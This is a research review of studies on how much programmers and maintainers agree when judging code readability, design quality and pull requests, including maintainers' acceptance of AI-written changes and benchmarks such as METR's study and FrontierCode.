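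Agreement was still very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 overall (chance-level agreement would be 0). It was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate programmers and 0.16 among advanced ones. Experience may help a little, but even advanced programmers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The study had no comparison group without the 12 aspects, so it can't show whether the shared list improved agreement.

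If 70% of answers had been "readable", for example, an alpha of 0.14 would mean that two people gave the same answer about 64% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. Like kappa, alpha tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four datasets of labels for ordinary text in which people agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha was below 0.45. The same effect may have lowered alpha here, because most of the programmers rating each solution chose "readable" for 93 of the 120 solutions. Most chose "unreadable" for 16 solutions, and the other 11 had no clear majority.

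The choice of code probably lowered agreement as well. The researchers had removed any solution that was long or meaningless or that didn't run, so the rest may have been too similar for reviewers to tell apart reliably. Whole pull requests vary more. An alpha of 0.14 is good evidence that programmers don't share a standard for comparing short, working solutions, but they might agree more on whether a 900-line method is less readable than a 20-line one.

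Automatic measures of readability can disagree with each other and match programmers' judgments poorly. Sergeyuk and colleagues ran four on the same 120 solutions. One classed 118 as readable and another only 73. The best measure had a correlation of 0.33 with the programmers' majority verdicts, and the other three had almost none.

### Which maintainability judgements are disputed?

The evidence suggests that agreement declines gradually as the question moves from what is visible in the code to a choice between designs. Reviewers can rank methods by length or number of parameters much as their colleagues would. They agree less on whether a method should be refactored, and less still on whether it belongs in another class. They can also disagree on where to set a limit, even for the simplest counts.

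In the shop's discount function, then, Ana and Ben should easily agree that `c` is a shorter name than `country`, and probably that `country` is clearer. They may disagree about whether the short name is bad enough to delay the change. They are least likely to agree about replacing the conditions with a table of rates. Calling all maintainability judgements "subjective" hides these differences in agreement.

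People may also agree well on whether code needs work when the problem is visible. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports a small test in which developers chose whether to accept, reject or refactor pieces of AI-written code, some of which contained one of seven kinds of smell, such as old code left in as a comment. The developers accepted 83% of the code without smells as it was and wanted to refactor 77% of the code with smells. These percentages don't measure agreement between developers, but such a large contrast would be unlikely if their standards had been unrelated. The comparison was easy, though, because it set code with a known smell against code with none. Mäntylä's students had to judge methods with several faults of different sizes, which is closer to what reviewers face.

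The low figures for readability don't by themselves show that reviewers agree less about readability than about bugs. Erata and colleagues' small study found a kappa of 0.13 for verdicts on program behaviour, which is almost the same as the alpha of 0.14 for readability. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different people, code and questions.

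## Why do judgements of design differ, and when do they converge?

Two reviewers may disagree about a design because the criteria are vague, their knowledge of the codebase differs, their tastes differ, or each of them is inconsistent. Some evidence supports each explanation. In one set of experiments, people who worked through examples together agreed more about which classes did too much, while people who had learned the definition well did not reliably agree more. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In a Norwegian study, two experts picked the same system as the easiest of four to maintain, but it turned out to be the third easiest.

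### Are the criteria too vague?

Some studies of code quality deliberately leave the criteria open. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that Buse and Weimer left readability undefined when they collected the short-fragment ratings described in the previous section, because they wanted people's unguided opinions. So two of their raters could disagree if one judged the layout and the other the names.

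A clear definition should reduce this kind of disagreement. Researchers at the Federal University of Bahia in Brazil tested this and several other possible influences in four linked experiments on god classes, which are classes that do too much of a program's work. The first experiment had 11 undergraduates, and the other three each had 17 to 25 graduate students, most of whom had worked as software developers. All the participants had a list of guiding questions, such as whether a class had more than one responsibility. The researchers compared the participants' answers with each other and with answers the researchers had agreed on among themselves.

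| What differed | Agreement among participants | Match with the researchers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Having a tool that displayed the program's structure | Mostly unchanged | No clear difference |
| Professional experience | Higher for one of six programs | Slightly better with experience |
| Score in a quiz on the definitions | Mixed | No clear difference |
| Size of the program | Lower for larger programs | Worse for larger programs |
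| Training with examples and discussion | Higher for three of four programs | Slightly better with training |

The Bahia team found mostly "substantial" agreement for small programs and "moderate" agreement for larger ones. These figures aren't comparable with the kappas of about zero that Alkharabsheh and colleagues found for god classes, because the Bahia team used a different coefficient, Finn's.

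Knowing the definition well did not reliably increase agreement. Participants with good quiz scores agreed less than the others on two of the six small programs, and more on two of the four larger ones. Before the fourth experiment, the researchers trained participants by showing them some classes and explaining why each was or wasn't a likely god class. Participants then judged other classes, and the whole group discussed where their answers differed. They later agreed more than the third group, which had only read about god classes.

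The vagueness may therefore be mostly about where to set the limit. Defining a god class as one that does too much leaves open how much is too much, and examples can settle that. However, the researchers who explained the examples also decided the right answers, so participants may have matched those answers better because they had learned the researchers' preferences. The groups also came from different semesters rather than from random assignment. Still, a team may benefit from agreeing on even a somewhat arbitrary limit.

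### Does working on the same code help?

Developers who share a codebase may also share conventions that no definition covers. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, after their earlier survey found almost no agreement on readability (an alpha of 0.14). They recruited ten Java programmers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, who had all worked on a shared codebase. Each programmer rated the same 30 AI-written snippets on five-point scales, one for readability and one for each of the 12 aspects used in the earlier survey.

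The intraclass correlation for readability was 0.78. For 11 of the 12 aspects, it ranged from 0.53 (whether the code used familiar patterns) to 0.81 (whether its functionality was logically separated or needed refactoring). The team describes most of these values as moderate to good. The correlation for the remaining aspect, "visual organization" (the balance of coloured blocks on the screen), was −0.03. Informal comments suggested that participants hadn't understood this scale, so even colleagues can need clearer criteria.

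Shared background may not explain the whole rise from 0.14 to 0.78, because the studies also used different methods. In the earlier survey, each programmer judged only a few of the solutions, so most of the possible ratings were missing, and the only choices were readable or not. In the later study, everyone rated everything on a finer scale, and agreement was measured with a different statistic. Similar levels of experience probably don't explain the rise, since the ten programmers' experience ranged from one or two years to more than ten.

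It is also unclear what the 0.78 refers to. An intraclass correlation can describe the scores of a single rater or the average scores of the whole group, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't specify which they calculated. Averages are more reliable. If *r* is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of *k* raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten raters, an R of 0.78 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.26. Developers with varied backgrounds have agreed about as much. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine of them rated original and restructured code, and the average weighted kappa between two raters was about 0.30. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is usually close to a single-rater intraclass correlation. The comparison is rough because the code was different, but the JetBrains programmers may have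 agreed far more than strangers would, or no more than strangers would.

Schnappinger and colleagues' data provide firmer support for a modest effect, as substantial disagreements were less common between raters from the same company. All raters used the same scales, although coworkers may have rated different classes from the other raters.

#### Authors and lead developers

Colleagues can also disagree because they have different roles or know the code to different degrees. *Software evolvability* (Mäntylä, 2009) describes a study in which 12 developers judged code smells in their own company's software. Regular developers reported more duplicated code than lead developers, who reported more parallel inheritance hierarchies, in which adding a class to one family means adding a matching class to another. Developers who knew a module better reported more classes that were too small to be worth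 keeping. The developers seem to have noticed the problems that their own work exposed them to.

The two developers who had been at the company longest, for seven years, saw far fewer smells than the other ten. They had written much of the code, so they may have been attached to it or found it easier to understand. One lead developer suggested that people get used to smells. Mäntylä treats the difference as weak evidence because it could be due to chance. The developers had also mostly rated the modules they worked on, probably from memory.

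Having written the code may affect a person's judgement of it more than general experience does. In Mäntylä's experiment with students, none of whom had written the code, neither work experience nor self-rated knowledge of Java meaningfully predicted their ratings. When an author and a reviewer disagree about whether code is hard to follow, both may be accurately describing how hard it is for them.

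### Personal taste or inconsistency?

People can agree on the features of two programs and still disagree about which one they prefer. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 people with a background in software engineering to choose between pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem. To qualify, they had to judge eight pairs correctly on points such as which program had more comments or was more modular. For one pair in the main task, which calculated Fibonacci numbers, two raters preferred the version with few comments and a third strongly preferred the version with many.

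Vague criteria can't explain that disagreement, but one choice doesn't show that a person's preference is stable. If people's tastes are stable, their earlier ratings should help predict their later ones. Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, three of a person's readability ratings and asked it to predict that person's other ratings. It did slightly worse than a conventional program trained only on other people's ratings. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 0.38 against the program's 0.39 for complete methods, and at most 0.35 against 0.37 for short fragments. This is only weak evidence against stable tastes, because three examples may be too few to convey anyone's taste and a newer model might make better use of them.

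The same team then looked for inconsistency in a sample of 384 pairs of ratings from each of two datasets. In each pair, the same person had rated two different snippets. Two researchers judged whether any visible difference in the code could explain the ratings, even if they disagreed with the reasoning, and a third settled their disagreements. They found no possible explanation for 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer's collection and 23% of those from the other dataset.

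These percentages probably overstate the problem. Nobody rated the same snippet twice, so the researchers had to judge which ratings contradicted each other, and they may have overlooked a rater's reason for the difference. In their published example, someone rated one fragment neutral and a similar one readable, which could be a difference of one point on a five-point scale. Also, most of the raters were students, and professionals may be more consistent.

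Inconsistency matters because it limits how closely two people's ratings can match. If their lapses are independent of each other, then:

observed correlation = correlation between their settled opinions × √(a × b)

Here *a* and *b* are the correlations between each person's own ratings of the same code on two occasions. If both were 0.5 for Ana and Ben, their ratings would correlate at only 0.5 even if their tastes were identical. Mäntylä's students' answers on whether to refactor a method correlated at 0.34 to 0.38. If the students were also this inconsistent, their settled opinions would correlate at roughly 0.7, and much of their apparent difference in taste would be noise. Having people rate some of the code again a few weeks later would help to separate real differences in taste from noise.

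### Is disagreement an error?

On one view, design quality is a fact about the code. If two reviewers disagree about which design is easier to maintain, at least one is wrong, and the effort needed for later changes will show who. On the other view, the question has no answer until someone specifies who will maintain the code and what they will need to change.

Simula Research Laboratory in Norway paid four companies to build the same web system independently, which made it possible to test expert judgements against later work. Two experienced engineers separately assessed the four versions. When Simula later needed to move the system to a new platform and add a reporting feature, it hired six developers, each working alone, to make the changes. *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compares the experts' rankings with the results. In the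 table, 1 is the most maintainable.

| System | First expert | Second expert | Average hours of work | Defects introduced (weighted) | Rank by results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 84 | 15 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 131 | 21 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 59 | 9.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 63 | 10 | 2 |

The experts agreed with each other much better than with the results. They put five of the six possible pairs of the four systems in the same order, but the first expert matched the results on only three pairs and the second on only two. They disagreed only about systems B and C. The first gave more weight to size and simplicity, and the second to the principles of object-oriented design. The large system B then took more than twice as many hours as C, which the developers described as messy but easy to learn.

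If design quality is a matter of fact, it seems clear that one expert was right about B and C, and that both were wrong about A. A simple count of code smells ranked all four systems correctly, although with only four systems that could easily be luck. Counting smells per line of code would have put B, the worst system, first.

But the experts had qualified their rankings. They wrote that C might be easy to change in small ways but couldn't realistically be extended much, that D might be a good choice for large extensions, and that B's design would have suited a larger system. The tasks were small or medium-sized, so C's success doesn't contradict what they wrote. The results do contradict their judgement of A, which they expected to do well as long as extensions were not too large.

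The results are also too few to support firm conclusions. Each developer worked on two systems, but the second took about half as long because they had learned from the first, so Yamashita and Counsell used only the first round. That left two developers each for A and C and one each for B and D. The two who worked on A needed 57 and 110 hours, so the choice of developer mattered almost as much as the choice of system.

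#### What the maintainers noticed

The experts' predictions were incomplete because they missed some of the factors that affected the developers' work. In *Do code smells reflect important maintainability aspects?*, Yamashita and Moonen identified 13 such factors from interviews with the six developers, and the experts had mentioned nine of them. All six developers talked about the technical platform and the simplicity of the code, which suggests that some qualities matter to most maintainers.

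Developers most often mentioned whether the design was consistent, a factor the experts had missed. In system D, a developer who had changed one class could change similar classes the same way. In A and C, developers kept finding code that contradicted what they had learned elsewhere in the system. Only one developer mentioned comments and none mentioned standard naming conventions, though the experts had considered both important.

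Yamashita and Moonen suggest that the experts had too little time to go into detail and didn't know which changes were coming. Some problems depended on those changes. For example, widely used parts of one system assumed that every identifier would be a whole number, but the new platform used text. A reviewer could have spotted that assumption years earlier without knowing it would cause trouble.

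The two views are easier to reconcile when the question is specific. An expert can be wrong about which version a newcomer can move to the new platform in the fewest hours, because that question has a correct answer. Judging which version is more maintainable also depends on what changes people expect and how likely those changes are. The 25 programmers surveyed by Mokhova's team said that the importance of comments, modularity, complexity and readability depended on company and project requirements. If Ana and Ben disagree about the table of rates, they could make progress by discussing the shop's plans for new countries instead of the code.

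However, reviewers can rarely tell from later effort who was right. Simula had four versions of the same system, but an ordinary team merges only one and never finds out how much work the alternative would have caused.

### What conventions and discussion change

Written conventions can change which problems reviewers report. Mäntylä and Lassenius observed review meetings at a company whose coding standard required programmers to mark variables whose values never change. Reviewers there reported 13 missing markers, compared with two in the student reviews, and Mäntylä attributes part of the difference to the standard. This doesn't show that reviewers with a shared standard agree more about the same code. A written list of criteria is probably not enough, since Sergeyuk's team used the same 12 aspects in the survey that found almost no agreement. At Google, experienced reviewers also certify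 developers in a language once they are confident that the developers understand its style and best practices. This resembles the Bahia training, but the certification's effect on agreement is unknown.

Discussion can produce a shared ranking even among people who never meet. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026), five senior engineers ranked eight snippets by how hard they were to understand. They reached a stable consensus over three rounds, in which they saw anonymous summaries of the group's answers and could revise their own. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to a senior colleague, but people may still move towards the majority just because it is the majority.

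A separate test with 44 students suggests that the engineers' consensus was more than conformity. The students answered questions about the same snippets, including what the code would output for a given input. The time they took matched the engineers' ranking better than any of the other 13 measures, while their ratings of difficulty matched it only weakly. The test used only eight snippets, and understanding a snippet is a narrower task than judging a design. But if the result holds more widely, people's ratings may make readability look more subjective than it is, and timing how long people take to understand code would be a better way to settle some disputes.

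## Do reviewers agree on whether to accept a change, including one written by AI?

Reviewers often disagree about whether to accept a change. In one study of two large open-source communities, 15% to 37% of patches had votes both for and against. When maintainers looked again at human-written changes that their own projects had merged years earlier, they accepted only 68% of them. They accepted AI-written changes much less often, and some of the AI-written changes had functional faults that automated tests had missed.

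### Split votes on human-written changes

Some projects ask reviewers to vote for or against a patch (a proposed change) as well as comment on it. Hirao, Ihara and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement Among Reviewers*, studied reviews in Qt, an application framework, and OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. They had earlier found that reviewers usually didn't reach a consensus, and they now advised patch authors to choose reviewers who often agree with other people's decisions. Following that advice would reduce split votes but not necessarily improve reviews, because a reviewer who approves every patch without reading it can still agree with most decisions.

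*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) later analysed 49,694 reviews from the same two communities. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied had both positive and negative scores.

This may be less agreement than it seems. If two reviewers each approved 80% of patches but chose which ones at random, they would split on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them. Without knowing how often reviewers in these communities approve patches, we can't tell whether they agreed more than they would have by chance. The votes probably weren't independent, since later reviewers can usually see earlier comments, and someone who disagrees with a colleague may prefer not to vote. Reviewers might well have split more often if they had voted without seeing each other's scores.

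Hirao and colleagues found that projects often merged even the patches with the most divided votes after discussion or careful revision, or once the timing was right. But the reviewers of one Qt patch argued for five days about whether its scope was sufficient and never agreed. The patch's author, who had stayed out of the discussion, abandoned it a month later. It was the author's last submission to that part of Qt, despite several earlier contributions.

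In *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 22 developers, who described conflicts during review as common and normal. The researchers used "conflict" to mean a difference of opinion that also involves negative emotions and a feeling that the other person is getting in the way. They attributed conflicts mainly to the exchange of competing ideas, and found that a conflict can improve the code if people resolve it constructively.

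Design is one thing people fight about. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues reproduce an angry email about a proposed change to the Linux kernel. The sender's complaints included the design judgement that a single understandable condition would have been enough.

Voting records omit some of these disputes because developers at companies such as Microsoft also discuss changes face to face. A reviewer who loses an argument in person may then approve the change online.

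### Would maintainers accept the same change again?

Researchers can test how repeatable a decision is by giving a change that a project has already accepted to a maintainer who doesn't know its history. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a study of whether AI-written code that passes automated tests is good enough to merge. It needed human-written changes for comparison.

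The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people had reported in open-source projects. An AI agent receives the project's code and the problem report and writes a fix, which the benchmark checks with tests the agent hasn't seen. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

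The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. According to METR's counts for the individual models, 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be changes that had failed them, which METR included as a check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

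Reviewers accepted 32 of the 47 human-written changes, or about 68%. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. METR concluded that the last stage of accepting a change is partly subjective.

That explains only some of the rejections. If the maintainers rated every change they accepted at 80% or higher, then they also rated about eight of the 15 they rejected above 80%, and seven below. So they considered about half of the rejected changes nearly finished, but thought the other half needed more substantial work, even though the projects had merged them.

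#### What the 68% can and cannot show

Only one maintainer reviewed each change in the study, years after the original decision, so the 68% doesn't measure how often two reviewers agree under the same conditions. A project's conventions can change in that time, and a maintainer might now reject a change they once approved.

The conditions also differed from normal review, which could have raised or lowered the figure. The maintainers couldn't use the automated checks that normally run on every change, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them that the changes had passed tests and asked them to ignore any lack of new tests. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, since that code was already in their projects.

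In ordinary review, a request for changes isn't a final rejection, because the author can revise the code and have the maintainer look at it again. The people who wrote these 47 changes may have gone through several such rounds, but here nobody could respond to the new objections.

The sample is also small. With 47 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%.

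Finally, all 47 were changes that a project had once accepted. If the maintainers had approved 68% of changes at random, they would still have approved about 68% of these. To calculate a kappa, METR would also have needed to resubmit changes that the projects had rejected and see whether the maintainers accepted fewer of them. The result is good evidence that a past merge doesn't guarantee approval by a maintainer today, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from personal standards.

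### Why did maintainers reject AI code that passed its tests?

METR used the human changes to adjust the AI models' scores. If maintainers accept only 68% of human changes that were good enough to merge, it would be unfair to expect them to accept 100% of equally good AI changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. It assumed that maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the tests.

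The maintainers' scores for the five AI models were on average about 35 percentage points lower than the test scores before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while maintainers accepted the models' solutions to about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The adjustment treats the 68% as exact, but that figure comes from only 47 changes. If the true rate were 54%, the gap would shrink to about 15 points, and if it were 80%, the gap would grow to about 29. In either case, the changes did considerably better on the tests than with the maintainers.

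METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting any change that passed the tests and that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half of their scores on the tests alone, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

For each rejected change, the maintainers gave one main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs.
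- **Breaking other code:** it caused faults elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** it was too long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

Newer models tended to fail for less serious reasons, though not always. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests but had a core functional fault. The share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'.

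The maintainers, who know these projects best, judged that some of the changes didn't work, so they weren't just enforcing their taste. But METR doesn't report whether a second maintainer confirmed the alleged faults, and in the small studies that collected separate verdicts, reviewers often disagreed about whether a reported fault was real. Each rejection also had only one main reason, so a change rejected for a bug may have been badly written as well.

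The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was about 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one maintainer in the study, so the difference between those two projects could equally come from the individual maintainers or from stricter standards at pytest.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes if it required a maintainer's approval. These estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's problems take people similar amounts of time. The evidence that scores based on maintainers' approval rose more slowly than test scores is even weaker. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models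 that were the best available at release.

The study improved on a smaller one from 2025, in which METR's own staff were the reviewers. The earlier study covered 18 tasks and one model, and had no human baseline. Its tasks were much harder, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average. Human solutions in the newer study changed about 17 lines on average, so the figures above apply to small fixes.

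#### The limits of automated tests

A benchmark's tests can accept a faulty solution because they don't cover the broken part, or reject a valid one because they require details that weren't in the problem description. METR's main result concerns the first kind of error. To look for the second, METR had maintainers review 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid solution, although METR hadn't chosen these changes at random.

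OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that SWE-bench Verified no longer gives a meaningful signal of coding ability, because of design flaws and contamination (models having already seen the problems or their solutions). OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

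In the audit, five experienced engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, their most common label was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. A separate review by AI agents, which a researcher then checked, gave that label to only 4.1%. OpenAI doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with each other.

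### How mergeable is AI-written code now?

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, without the feedback a human contributor normally gets, and METR thought better prompting could resolve many of the remaining faults. More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

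*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the criteria for judging solutions. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets, including less serious ones such as style and readability.

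The benchmark grades the agent's work in several ways. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail if they are any good. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

Maintainers also have to test their own criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid solution that differs from the expected one to make sure it passes. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review each task.

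One of the tasks asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which the whole project should use to print warnings. For a warning of more than one line, the maintainer wanted code like this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function only for the first line:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
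std::cerr << "Make a backup first.\n";
```

Both versions currently print the same text in the same place, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a file, the second will send only the first line to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the model's solution scored zero.

The concern is reasonable, but another maintainer might have merged the code and asked for a tidier version later. As with design quality in general, people can agree on what is wrong and still disagree about how much it matters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading is subjective. Their criteria apply one maintainer's standards to every model, which makes the models easier to compare, but other maintainers of the same project might set different standards.

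#### Current scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version in October. This version largely keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as whether a change fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
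| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its changes. A solution that clears every blocker but misses some lesser criteria earns only partial marks, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker is probably higher than the score. The scores also can't be compared with METR's, because the tasks here are larger, the requests deliberately leave things for the agent to work out, and there is no figure for human contributors under the same rules.

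Cognition does provide a hint about how human code would do. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, its reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. When Cognition audited the merged code, it often found subtle edge cases, and it once found a security vulnerability, which it reported to the maintainers. Some of the differences may not be corrections, since a task can ask for something slightly different from the original change. Still, like METR's 68%, this suggests that a closer look at merged human code often reveals reasons to change it.

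### What do merge rates on GitHub show?

Maintainers now decide on large numbers of AI-written pull requests, and the share they merge varies widely between studies. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers had merged 57% of the closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) reports that they merged 73.5% of agents' pull requests that restructured Python code. That figure includes pull requests that were still open, and if we leave those out, it rises to 79%.

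Whether projects accept AI-assisted changes more often than human ones can depend on how researchers compare them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration of servers, networks and other infrastructure. In some, the developers hadn't openly credited an AI agent, but their commits contained traces of one. Projects merged 87.4% of these, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests. Within the same project, however, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for the AI-assisted ones.

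Both results can be true if AI-assisted pull requests go mostly to projects that merge nearly everything. The table shows this with two imaginary projects.

| | Human pull requests | AI-assisted pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged by the lenient project | 95% | 91% |
| Merged by the strict project | 70% | 66% |
| Share sent to the lenient project | 40% | 90% |
| Merged overall | 80% | 88.5% |

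Each project merges a smaller share of its AI-assisted pull requests than of its other pull requests, yet the AI-assisted ones have a higher merge rate across all projects combined. The overall rate therefore depends as much on where people use AI agents as on the quality of the code.

Barrak and colleagues found that projects merged pull requests openly disclosed as agent-written 8.4 percentage points less often than human-written ones of the same type in the same project. Maintainers may be stricter with code they know to be AI-written, or developers may disclose AI use more often when an agent has done most of the work. The researchers didn't assign the disclosure labels at random, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

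#### Who reviewed the change?

A merge may not involve a second person. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. The same account submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. In many of the agent cases, the submitter was presumably a developer who had asked an agent for the change. That developer may have read the code carefully, but didn't need anyone else's agreement to merge it.

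Many AI pull requests have no visible review either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of agent pull requests in fairly popular projects had no recorded review. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. A maintainer can read and merge a change without commenting, so the 61% includes an unknown number of pull requests that someone did review.

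In projects with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that they simply pay less attention to AI-written code. But about 26% of their comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of those on human work. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include brief ones such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

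Human review of AI-written changes seems to have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people.

Whether that review is independent depends on how one classifies the developer who gave the agent its task. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. Counting the developer as the author seems better for measuring agreement, because someone who asked for a change, and perhaps guided the agent through it, is already committed to the approach.

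AI-written code can take people more work to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. This could be because reviewers are more careful with AI-written code, or because the code needs more correction.

 The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more careful with AI-written code, or that the code needs more correction.

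Human review is also associated with a higher merge rate. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 68% of the agent pull requests that only people had reviewed, compared with 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. Maintainers may choose to review pull requests that already look promising, so this difference doesn't show that human review improved the code.

#### What did maintainers merge?

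A merge is weak evidence of careful review, and the strongest support for this comes from checking merged code. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged pull requests in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three delivered a smaller one, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

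The maintainers' decisions had some value. Only six of the 23 rejected pull requests that the researchers could rerun did what the agent had claimed, a much lower share than among the merged ones. But the two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers selected and tested them differently.

Merge decisions were more closely related to the agent's track record in the project than to the content of the change. Maintainers merged roughly a third of the pull requests from agents with the weakest track records and 70% from those with the strongest. Including tests or measurements made no detectable difference to whether a pull request was merged. Trusting an agent that has done well before is sensible when time is short, but a merge then partly reflects the agent's earlier changes. Rejections are also hard to interpret, since maintainers gave no reason for 61% of them.

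Merged changes can also have problems that an automatic tool would have caught. Of the 322 merged Python pull requests in the study by Almukhtar and colleagues, 129 triggered new warnings from a code-quality checker and 27 triggered new warnings from a security checker. Many of the quality warnings were about minor issues such as overlong lines, and the same changes often removed older warnings, so merging them may have been reasonable. The merge record doesn't show whether the maintainers weighed these problems or never noticed them.

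Even a visible human review can leave a change's main claim unchecked. Qi and colleagues describe a case in which the agent Devin submitted a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and claimed that it cut a slow calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the accompanying test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin had opened it, but nobody reported rerunning the measurement.

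## Does help from an AI critic make human review of code more reliable?

An AI critic, a language model that comments on problems in code, helps people report more of the bugs in short programs. There is much less evidence that it makes their final judgements more accurate. In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, AI critics caught far more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but in a separate test, critiques did not significantly help people pick the correct one of two programs. Reviewers who read an AI's comments first also tend to focus on the code those comments discuss, so they may agree more without catching more bugs.

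### Why AI developers collect human judgements of code

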